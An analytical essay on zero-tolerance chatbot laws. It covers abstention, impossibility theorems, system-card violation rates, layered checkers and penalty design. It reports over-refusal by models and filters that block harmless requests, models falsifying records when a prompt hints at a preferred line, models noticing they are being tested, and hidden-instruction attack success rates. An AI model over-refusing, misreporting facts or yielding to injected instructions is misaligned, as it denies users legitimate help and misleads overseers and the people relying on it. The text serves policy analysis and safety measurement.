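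Abstaining reduces a model's wrong answers but also loses some correct ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Both models still gave wrong answers because a model can make the same mistake twice.

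How often a model should abstain depends on how bad an error is. The 2025 paper proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds some level *t*, and scoring a correct answer as 1 point, an abstention as 0 and an error as −*t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty for an error is 9 points at *t* = 0.9 and 999,999 points at *t* = 0.999999. It grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, and at that limit a model that is never completely certain would never answer.

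Even a perfectly cautious system can't always answer everything it should. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a machine that must say yes to every statement provable from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic and no to every statement those axioms refute, but may abstain on the rest. No such machine exists, even though the statements it may abstain on are the ones that look hardest.

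### What "impossible" means for an operator

An operator might argue that zero tolerance is unjust because no operator can comply perfectly. This argument also depends on the premise that a law is unjust if it punishes people for failing to do what they cannot do.

The first premise, read literally, is false for any rule that only forbids outputs. A chatbot that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" breaks no such rule, and neither does one that the operator has switched off. Compliance becomes logically impossible only when the law also requires answers. For example, no machine could comply with a statute that required a chatbot to judge every statement of arithmetic true or false and punished every mistake.

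Operators usually mean that they can't comply perfectly and still offer a useful service. This is a claim about over-refusal, or declining requests that the rules permit. For undecidable rules and unbounded outputs, Amer and colleagues prove that any filter letting no violations through must over-refuse, but they don't say how often. The burden of a rule depends on that rate. Suppose a filter stops all ten of the example service's daily violations and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful replies. It then refuses about 100,000 lawful replies a day, or 10,000 for each violation it prevents. If it wrongly blocks one in a million, it refuses one lawful reply for each violation, and few people would call the rule oppressive.

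Refusals are not always safe either. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needs, though their theorem does not show that the blocked outputs include anything valuable.

Sometimes perfect compliance is possible but costs too much. Having a person check each of the example service's 10 million daily replies for 30 seconds would take over 10,000 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, that is about 17 cents per reply, nearly seven times the 2.5 cents the service would pay on average under New York's maximum penalty, and the reviewers would still make mistakes. Automated checks are far cheaper, but Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and others showing, under cryptographic assumptions, that a perfect filter can exist even when no efficient program can do the same filtering.

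The second premise is convincing when compliance is logically impossible. It is weaker when "cannot" means "cannot without giving something up", because the law often expects people to give up an activity that they can't carry on safely. A toymaker that can't keep lead out of its paint has to stop selling the toys, and hardly anyone thinks that unjust. To complete the argument, an operator has to add that the replies or money lost through strict compliance are worth more than the harm it would prevent. This may well be true of some rules, but it needs evidence about the particular rule, which the impossibility theorems don't provide.

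### A phone number, a claim to be human and self-harm

Suppose a court orders an operator never to let its chatbot print a certain phone number. Training alone can't guarantee compliance, because a model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes produce the wrong ones, however rarely, as Kalai and Vempala note of falsehoods. Barring bugs, a short program that searches the output for the number can. If the chatbot displays text as the model writes it, the program holds back the last few characters until they can no longer be the start of the number. The program takes very little computation and blocks nothing that the order permits, so the court can fairly require that the number never appear.

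The order is also easy to get around. A user can ask for the number in words, backwards or in an invented code. Programmers can add the common variants to the search, but they can't list every code. If the court had instead forbidden the chatbot to reveal the number, the operator would have to judge what a reader could work out from each reply.

A rule against claiming to be human is hard to apply because such claims can be hard to recognise, even though every one a chatbot makes is false. "I am human" is easy to find, but "when I was at school in Leeds" makes the same claim without the word "human". Either sentence may be harmless in a short story or a translation that the user asked for. A filter that blocked every first-person mention of a body, a childhood or a family would stop most violations, but it would also block a lot of fiction.

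None of the theorems rules out a very good filter for claims to be human. Kalai and colleagues expect pretrained models to have low error rates where the data has a learnable pattern, as it does for grammar and politeness, and claims to be human probably have one too. But a low rate is still above zero, and the example service must average no more than 1.4 violations per 100 billion replies if it is to probably get through a year without one. An operator can comply perfectly with a related rule, which requires it to keep a notice on the screen that the chatbot is artificial, because ordinary software displays the notice whatever the model writes. Lawmakers who insist on perfect compliance can require the notice instead, although some users may still believe a chatbot that claims to be human.

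A rule against encouraging self-harm can be impossible to apply correctly from the conversation alone. A nurse and a person in crisis may type the same question about the fatal dose of a painkiller. If legality depends on the effect on the reader, the same answer may be lawful for one and unlawful for the other. A filter that has only the conversation must treat both alike, so it will be wrong about one, and more computing power won't supply the missing information about the reader. The operator can refuse the whole subject, but then it also turns away a parent who asks about warning signs.

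California came close to enacting a rule of this kind. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviour (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products (Tech Policy Press, *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

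The bill's reach depends largely on the word "capable". Any model that gives every string a nonzero probability is capable of encouraging self-harm, and its operator can foresee this. On that reading, the bill would have banned every companion chatbot for children that composes its own replies, as Newsom feared. Educational chatbots outside the definition of a companion would have remained lawful, which supports Bauer-Kahan. A court could instead have read "foreseeably capable" to require a realistic likelihood of harm, but the bill would then have become a rate-based standard with no stated rate, and the court would have had to decide what likelihood was too high.

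## Violation rates measured in current models

Whether one violation per million replies is realistic for the example service depends on the rule, the users and the safeguards the operator places between them and the model. Developers publish some of the evidence in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Most of this evidence concerns the developers' own content policies, which overlap with the state laws on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content but often forbid more. For example, a reply that breaks OpenAI's harassment policy may be lawful.

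The rates also vary widely with the testing conditions. Testers may use ordinary traffic, prompts chosen for difficulty, long conversations, or users who are trying to cause a violation. Ordinary traffic includes the other three in their usual proportions, so its rate is the *p* of the whole service. The other rates apply only to a small and difficult part of that traffic.

### Ordinary traffic

OpenAI forecast violation rates for ordinary traffic before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Software then labelled the replacements that broke a policy. The sample was limited to text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

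The forecast rate per 100,000 replies was 8.6 violations for harassment, about 70 for disallowed sexual content (up from 50 with GPT-5.5) and about 20 for unacceptable replies about mental health (down from 30). At these rates, a service with 10 million replies a day would produce 860 harassment violations, 7,000 sexual content violations and 2,000 unacceptable mental health replies a day, while the example service has 10 violations.

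These forecasts count the model's replies before the product's filters block any. To reduce the rates to one in a million, the filters would have to catch nearly 99% of the harassing replies and about 99.9% of the sexual ones. The violation rate would also be lower under a law that covered only a small part of what the policy forbids. If one in 100 of the disallowed sexual replies broke a statute, the service would still commit 70 violations a day before filtering.

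The precision of the forecasts depends on the number of simulated conversations and the labeller's accuracy. OpenAI reports that the changes in sexual content and mental health passed a statistical test at the 10% level. A rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 would pass only if each simulation had roughly 80,000 conversations or more. With 100,000 conversations, the harassment figure would be based on about nine flagged replies, and a labeller that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 could produce that many through errors alone.

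OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. This is good agreement, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the labeller makes on both simulated and real traffic. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it will miss cases where a new model gradually leads a conversation toward a violation over 20 replies of its own.

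OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same method to coding work by OpenAI's own staff. Over 50,319 tasks, an automated labeller flagged GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, for 42 lapses of severity 3 or higher, or 0.083%. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for 66, or 0.131%. Milder lapses, at severity 1 or 2, occurred in 14.8% of GPT-6 Sol's tasks. Counting these would raise its rate by a factor of nearly 180, far more than the difference between the two models.

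Models sometimes notice that they are in a test. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this in 4.8% of the simulated tasks and Astra's in 8.8%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which any of the models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol stayed about the same. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on models noticing the test, though a model can presumably notice without writing that it has.

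### Hard test prompts

Most published rates come from test banks, which are fixed sets of prompts that are usually riskier than ordinary traffic. OpenAI builds its main test bank from difficult ChatGPT conversations, concentrating on cases its existing models handled badly. It runs the tests without the product's outer filters and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

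OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, includes a general test, a test of the stricter standards for users under 18, and a test with long simulated conversations. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on these tests, converted to violation rates.

| Subject | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, under-18 standards | Long simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
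| Self-harm | 6.6% | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| Sexual content | 8.6% | 2.9% | Not a category |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.8% | Not a category | Not a category |
| Emotional reliance | Not a category | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Eating disorders | Not a category | 19.2% | Not a category |
| Mental health | Not a category | Not a category | 1.9% |

The under-18 column is the closest match for California's and New York's laws, because those laws mainly concern what a chatbot writes to a child. Sexual content involving minors is a separate offence in most legal systems, whoever the user is.

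The two columns use different prompts and standards, so the self-harm row does not show that the model is five times safer with teenagers. The gap between hard prompts and ordinary traffic is much larger. For sexual content, the 8.6% in the table is about 120 times the July forecast of 0.07%, although the August version of the model is not identical to the July one.

Some of the test sets are small. OpenAI publishes each score to three decimal places, which limits the number of replies that could have produced a given set of scores. If every model in the comparison faced the same prompts, the general test graded more than 330 replies about self-harm, but the hate scores are consistent with a set of 57 replies and the extremism scores with a set of 53. With 57 replies, changing one verdict moves the rate by 1.8 percentage points. None of these sets is large enough to distinguish a rate of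 one in 10,000 from zero.

Figures from October 2025 show why trends in such tests are hard to interpret. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. On the hard prompts, the improvement varied much more. OpenAI's scores imply that the failure rate fell by roughly half, from 12.6% to 6.7%, for conversations about an intention to self-harm, and by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, for mental health. These reductions don't show how many people received a bad reply, because that depends on how often such conversations occur and how often the old model failed in them.

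Ten months later, the failure rate for self-harm on hard prompts was 6.6%, almost the same as after the update. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards, because the prompts, policies and graders change. If a developer keeps adding the cases its models get wrong, the failure rate can stay level while the models improve. The rate is useful for comparing models on the same day, which is mostly how OpenAI uses it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had matched or beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations.

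### Long conversations

In its long-conversation tests, OpenAI has software play the user and react to whatever the chatbot writes, because a test with a fixed conversation and one new reply can't show how a model responds to the consequences of its own earlier replies. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, so the results mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of a difficult user.

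On the self-harm test, 14.8% of replies from the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy, compared with 3.3% from the June version and 9.9% from GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The increase from June to August was statistically significant. An operator that relied in August on its June result would have underestimated the violation rate on this test by a factor of three.

OpenAI released the August model anyway, after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm. The simulated users may have put pressure on the model in ways that real ones rarely do, or the trial may have been too small to detect a change in something so uncommon. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference, which is fair, but a regulator would want to know the explanation before choosing which of the two measurements to put in a rule.

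The long-conversation figures are rates per reply, but some laws may assess violations per conversation. Suppose each conversation has 20 replies and 9.9% of replies break the rule. If the violations occur independently, 88% of conversations contain at least one. If every reply in the affected conversations breaks the rule, about 10% of conversations contain a violation. An operator can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the violations cluster.

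### Users who try to cause violations

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to test whether its models can be made to break their rules, either by a user directly or by instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. It reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%, so about one attempt in 480 succeeds, compared with one in 27 before. When a user tries to override the operator's instructions directly, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

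OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same family as the one used to measure the second figure, so the model may do less well against unfamiliar attackers. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean each one succeeds about 0.6% of the time. A rate per reply therefore understates what a persistent user can achieve, and it has no fixed meaning without the number of attempts. These attacks have goals such as stealing data and making payments, which are not the subjects of the chatbot laws, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a determined user could obtain, say, an explicit reply.

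Whether to count replies that users worked to elicit is also a policy question, which measurement can't settle. A user who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into claiming to be human has hardly been deceived, so a state could reasonably leave such replies out of the violation rate. It would be odd to leave out a reply that encourages a 14-year-old to self-harm, even if the 14-year-old had coaxed the chatbot into it.

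### Flattery, falsehoods and claims to be human

The eight categories in OpenAI's August benchmark are violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. The benchmark doesn't cover flattery, claims to be human, false statements about real people, or verbatim copying of protected text, all of which can create legal trouble for an operator.

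For flattery, researchers usually test sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that comparison doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 meets a limit of one in 1,000. OpenAI tests a related problem, emotional reliance, in which a chatbot encourages people to depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 7.9% of the hard under-18 prompts in that category. That figure is a poor stand-in for the rate at which the model would violate New York's ban on flattery, because a chatbot can praise a child's essay without encouraging dependence, or the reverse.

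OpenAI measures factual errors by having another model check each claim on the web. Its August card covers three difficult sets of prompts: fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had reported an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The last set is close to Arizona's complaint about inaccurate professional advice, but none of the sets isolates statements about real people, which may be defamatory if false. On the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were wrong between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it could abstain.

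An operator's instructions can matter more than the user's prompt. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models with downloadable weights fill in records from a fixed set of facts. The five scenarios included a tax return, a medical claim and the disclosure of water damage in a house. Each model did each task three times per condition, and the study used fixed rules to score whether each record was false or left out something required. The average rate of false records was 1.2% in the baseline and 24.8% when the prompt hinted at a preferred line for the report.

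The baseline shows that the models could do the task honestly, so the hint caused most of the falsehoods. Raising the stakes had no such consistent effect. Qi and colleagues conclude that a violation rate describes a model under a particular condition. For liability, this means that a developer's test results may be a poor guide to the violation rate once an operator adds its own instructions, especially if the operator wants the chatbot to sell something.

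### Over-refusal

A model can easily reach a low violation rate by refusing many requests, so a fair comparison also needs its refusal rate. OpenAI reports both for biology, covering severe requests, requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and harmless requests. The figures are for the models without the product's outer filters.

| Model | Unsafe replies to severe requests | Unsafe replies to dual-use requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
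|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused harmless requests far less often than GPT-5.5 but gave unsafe replies slightly more often. GPT-6 Astra then cut unsafe replies to severe requests by more than 95% but refused harmless requests twice as often. Both of its rates were still far lower than GPT-5.5's, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. In its wider tests, OpenAI found Astra both safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

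Whether the change in biology was worth it depends on the mix of requests a service receives. If it receives 1,000 harmless biology questions for every severe request, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra adds 11 refusals and prevents 0.055 unsafe replies, which is 200 extra refusals for each unsafe reply prevented. That ratio is well worth accepting to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd to accept it to prevent an overly warm compliment.

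An operator can move along this scale quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. At the model's launch in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests were harmless. On a service like the example, with perhaps 10 replies per session, 5% would be 50,000 sessions a day. Two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the blocks on biology by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it continued to block virology and toxicology.

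The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic still expected them to block some benign requests and to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while giving harmless replies to most harmful requests. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

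### How layers lower the rate

Operators rarely rely on the model alone. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to behave safely and adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop a reply partway through. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text before the user sees it, and another system checks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards, so the same model can have two violation rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

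Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, worked out how far repeated checking can reduce violations. Their models are now very old, but the mathematics still applies. One model writes a reply, and *n* checkers, all copies of a similar model, vote on whether it is acceptable. If *k* or more disapprove, the software discards the reply and asks for a new one, repeating this until a reply passes.

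The test used a customer-service chatbot that had to keep a password secret from a user trying to get it. Of 50 replies, 11 revealed something, a failure rate of 22%. Each reply then went to 50 checkers, which approved good replies 95.3% of the time and bad replies 18.4% of the time.

In the simplest version, a single disapproval is enough to reject a reply (*k* = 1). A bad reply must then get past all *n* checkers, which happens with probability *a*ᵇⁿ if their errors are independent and *a*ᵇ is the chance that one checker approves it. With *a*ᵍ as the chance that a checker approves a good reply, and *b* as the share of bad replies before checking, the odds that an approved reply is bad are

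*b*/(1 − *b*) × (*a*ᵇ/*a*ᵍ)ⁿ.

With the measured values, the odds of failure with n checkers are 0.28 × 0.193ⁿ, so each additional checker divides the odds by about five. One checker reduces the failure rate from 22% to about 5%, three reduce it to 0.2%, and eight would take it below one in a million. Failures fall exponentially as checkers are added, while the cost rises much more slowly. Including the cost of replacing rejected replies, an approved reply costs about 7.7 times as much as an unchecked one if there are three checkers, and about 23 times as much if there are eight.

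The scheme also limits over-refusal, because the user receives a new reply where an ordinary filter would refuse. When the checkers reject a good reply by mistake, the operator uses some extra computing time and the user waits a little longer. The benefit disappears when the checkers reject every reply on a subject.

### Errors that the checkers share

Some bad replies are much more likely to fool a checker than others, and those are the ones that get through. The first estimate assumes they are all equally likely to, so Watts and Sokol made a second, which gave each of the 50 replies its own approval rate. In the second estimate, to reduce failures tenfold, the operator must spend an additional 13.4 times the cost of an unchecked reply, up from 3.5 times in the first. Reaching one failure in a trillion costs 160 times as much as not checking, up from 41 times.

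The next test used six checkers and rejected any reply that four or more flagged. Of 1,000 approved replies, 32 were unsafe, or 3.2%. The simple estimate had predicted 2.2% and the second one 4.2%, so each was off by one percentage point. The simple estimate came close partly by luck, because the chatbot wrote fewer unsafe replies than expected, which hid much of the checkers' weakness. The system rejected 137 replies, 136 of them correctly, so the chatbot wrote 168 unsafe replies in total and 19% of them got through. If the unsafe replies had been equally convincing and the checkers' errors independent, only 8% should have gotten through.

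The projection to one in a trillion is even shakier, because it rests on 11 bad replies. A kind that makes up 1% of bad replies has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample that small. If the checkers approve that kind as readily as they approve good replies, adding more checkers won't help.

This can be put in a formula. Let *b* again be the violation rate before checking, *m* the chance that one checker misses a typical violation, and *s* the share of violations that every checker misses. As long as the checkers pass most good replies, the rate after *n* checks is about

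*b* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ].

Suppose that one reply in 10,000 breaks the rule before checking and that each checker misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, four checkers reduce the rate to one in 100 million, or one violation every ten days at 10 million replies a day. If the checkers share a blind spot that covers just 1% of violations, the rate is one in a million, or ten violations a day. Adding a hundred more checkers would barely change this, because they reduce only the part of the rate that falls exponentially, which is already negligible. The rate cannot fall below *b* × *s*, the rate before checking multiplied by the share of violations in the blind spot.

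A second layer of checking helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots because they have the same training, and different models may share them too if they learned from similar text. Checkers that read only the conversation all lack the same facts about the user, such as whether someone asking about a fatal dose is a nurse.

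OpenAI's tests of computer tasks suggest how much two safeguards, training and a written policy, can overlap. The testers gave models work in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments. A written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but reduced GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The same proportional reduction would have brought Astra's rate down to about 1.4%. Astra's training had probably already removed most of the mistakes that the policy prevents.

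One layer of safeguards can still prevent violations when another fails outright. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that an early variant without the outer biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem, and the new variant refused every request even without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only variants with the full safeguards, it would have found no violations and no sign that the model itself rarely refused.

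### Rates within reach

According to OpenAI's forecasts, a good model by itself breaks a broad content policy between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 ordinary replies. Filters that catch 90% to 99% of violations would reduce the harassment rate to between about nine in a million and one in a million. The example service's rate is therefore plausible for a chatbot with good filters, provided that the rule is no broader than OpenAI's policy on harassment. To probably get through a year without a violation, the service would need a rate of 1.4 in 100 billion. Even after a filter removed 99.9% of violations, the model's forecast rate for harassment would be more than 6,000 times higher than that, and further checks would be very hard to use to close the gap because of shared errors.

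The rates in the table, except in the row on factual questions, are OpenAI's figures for models without the product's outer filters, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Rule, or the nearest policy with a test | Condition | Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Ordinary traffic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unacceptable replies about mental health | Ordinary traffic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 10,000 |
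| Sexual content, users of all ages | Ordinary traffic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 1,000 |
| Self-harm, under-18 standards | Hard prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 100 |
| Sexual content, under-18 standards | Hard prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 100 |
| Self-harm | Long conversations with difficult users | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 10 |
| Emotional reliance, the nearest to flattery | Hard prompts, under-18 standards | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 10 |
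| False answers to factual questions | Hard prompts | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 |
| Overriding the operator's instructions | Users trying to cause violations | GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 10,000 per attempt |
| Claims to be human, verbatim copying | All | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not a category in OpenAI's August benchmark |

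## Zero tolerance and the incentives it creates

How an operator responds to a zero-tolerance rule depends on the penalty. If each violation brings a fine, the operator can keep the service running, pay for the violations it fails to prevent, and weigh those fines against the cost of more prevention. If the penalty is a ban, or a fine big enough to close the company, the operator loses nothing until the first violation and then loses everything.

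New York's act has elements of both. It imposes a fine for each violation, and the attorney general can also ask a court for orders that, as Levy reports, could shut the chatbot down. A large technology company could treat the $5.3 million a year that the example service might owe New York as a running cost, but many startups could not survive it.

### The rate an operator chooses under a price

Let *C*(*p*) be the yearly cost of holding the violation rate at *p*, including filters, staff and the business lost when the chatbot refuses lawful requests. This cost rises as *p* falls, and usually rises faster the closer *p* gets to zero. If the service sends *N* replies a year and the expected penalty for each violation is *F*, the operator's total cost is

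*C*(*p*) + *NpF*.

Lowering *p* by a small amount Δ costs about −*C*′(*p*)Δ, where *C*′ is the slope of *C* (negative, because lower rates cost more). It saves *NF*Δ in penalties. The operator keeps lowering the rate until the two are equal, which happens when

−*C*′(*p*) = *NF*.

If each violation does harm worth *H*, the total cost to society is *C*(*p*) + *NpH*, and the same reasoning gives −*C*′(*p*) = *NH* for the best rate. The operator therefore chooses the socially best rate when *F* = *H*. Legislators need to know *H*, but not how good filters are or what rate is achievable, because the operator has that information and a reason to use it. The best rate is usually above zero, so a zero-tolerance rule enforced by fines still results in a tolerated violation rate, which the operator chooses.

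Suppose the example service can cut its violations tenfold for every extra 0.01 cents it spends per reply, or $365,000 a year. The figure is invented, but independent checkers would follow the same pattern. If the service starts with one violation in a million replies, the first tenfold cut prevents 3,285 violations a year at about $111 each. The next prevents 329 at about $1,100 each, and the one after that prevents 33 at about $11,000 each. Solving the equation for this cost gives *Np* = $158,500/*F* violations a year.

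| Expected penalty per violation | Violation rate chosen | Violations a year | Extra safety spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1,585 | $132,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 23 million | 159 | $497,000 |
| $25,000 | 1 in 576 million | 6.3 | $1.01 million |
| $3.1 million | 1.4 in 100 billion | 0.05 | $1.77 million |

If a violation does $1,000 of harm, the best penalty is $1,000. Raising it to $25,000 would prevent another 152 violations a year at an average cost of about $3,350 each, more than three times the harm avoided. The penalty would have to be about $3.1 million to make the operator choose the rate that gives a 95% chance of a year without violations.

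The estimates in the lower rows are optimistic because checkers share blind spots. If those blind spots keep the violation rate from falling below one in 100 million, about 37 violations a year remain. A higher penalty then pushes the operator to invent a different kind of safeguard, refuse whole subjects or leave the market.

Setting *F* equal to *H* also works only if *C* includes everyone's costs, including those of users whose requests are refused. Otherwise, the fine can cause too much refusal. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 10,000 lawful requests for each violation it stops, and each refusal costs the operator one cent in lost business and the user 20 cents in inconvenience. With *F* and *H* both at $1,000, the operator installs the filter because it loses $100 in business but avoids a $1,000 fine. Its users lose $2,000 for every $1,000 of harm prevented.

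### Violations that nobody finds

*F* is an average over all violations, including those that nobody discovers. If the state punishes a share *d* of them with a fine *f*, then *F* = *d* × *f*, and the right fine is *H*/*d*. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) introduced this way of weighing the size of a punishment against its probability. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that damages should likewise equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer is held liable. If a violation does $1,000 of harm and the state punishes 1% of violations, the fine should be $100,000, four times New York's maximum.

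Rare, large fines cost less to enforce, and they are fairly predictable for a big service. At 3,650 violations a year and 1% detection, the example service would pay about 37 fines a year. A startup with 10,000 replies a day and the same violation rate would pay one fine about every 27 years. The startup might reasonably ignore the risk, especially if it has less than $100,000 to lose.

Operators can also change *d* themselves. Suppose the state would find 10% of violations with an operator's logs and 0.1% without them. Deleting the logs reduces the expected cost of a $25,000 fine from $2,500 to $25. It also destroys the records that engineers need to find and fix the failures.

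Lawmakers can respond by requiring logs and punishing concealment more severely than the violations themselves. American water-pollution law works roughly this way. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) studies paper mills that report their own discharges every month, where employees who deliberately misreport risk jail. The reports showed no significant difference between months with and without an inspector present, so the threat seems to deter misreporting. Copying this system for chatbots would be harder, because the records are private conversations, many of them with children.

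### When one violation is ruinous

For a cliff, let *V* be the value of the business, which the operator loses if it commits any violation during the year. If violations are independent, the chance of a clean year is about e⁻ᴺᵖ. The operator now minimises *C*(*p*) + *V*(1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ), and the condition becomes

−*C*′(*p*) = *NV*e⁻ᴺᵖ.

When the operator expects far less than one violation a year, the last factor is close to 1 and the cliff works like a fine of *V*. At 3,650 violations a year, the factor is practically zero, so a modest improvement earns almost no reward. Even if the example service cut its violations a hundredfold, to about 37 a year, its chance of a clean year would be below one in a thousand trillion. Under a $1,000 fine per violation, the same improvement would save the operator $3.6 million a year. A cliff therefore gives an operator a strong incentive to eliminate its last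 few violations, but almost no incentive to cut them from thousands to dozens.

An operator whose compliance is far from perfect can leave the market or gamble on not being caught. Suppose the business is worth $100 million and the regulator discovers one in 10,000 violations. The example service then has a 69% chance of surviving the year, and each additional violation costs it about $6,900 on average. Poor enforcement therefore makes zero tolerance work roughly like a fine per violation, except that chance determines who pays. One operator can lose its whole business while an equally careful competitor pays nothing.

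### Arguments over strict penalties

One argument for strict liability is that victims need compensation whether or not the operator was careful. A child harmed by a chatbot is no better off because the operator took care. In testimony on a Maryland bill, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, proposed making operators and developers pay for injuries even if they had "exercised all reasonable care". The compensation argument supports damages for people who are hurt, but it gives much less support to penalties for replies that hurt nobody, particularly when the money goes to the state.

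Strict penalties give an operator a continuing reason to improve, because every violation it prevents saves it money, even when it does so through changes that no court would have thought to demand. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, an operator that has already done what a court would require saves nothing in penalties by doing more. Strict penalties also spare courts a dispute between experts over whether the operator's filters were reasonable, though under a vague rule, such as a ban on flattery, courts must still decide whether a particular compliment broke it.

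In 2026, California legislators considered deleting the words "institute reasonable measures" from SB 243's rule on sexual content for minors, which would leave a plain duty to prevent it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 300*, 2026). TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that a single instance could bring liability despite the "probabilistic nature of AI systems". They added that the bill risked treating companies that take extensive precautions the same as those that take none. The committee replied that, if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

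SB 243 sets damages per violation, so an operator whose violations injure ten people owes far less than one whose violations injure 10,000. The complaint about equal treatment would be fair against a law that imposed the same penalty for any number of violations. But the committee's reply is too hasty, because at the rates developers have measured, any large service will produce some violations, and a single one is weak evidence of how safe the service is.

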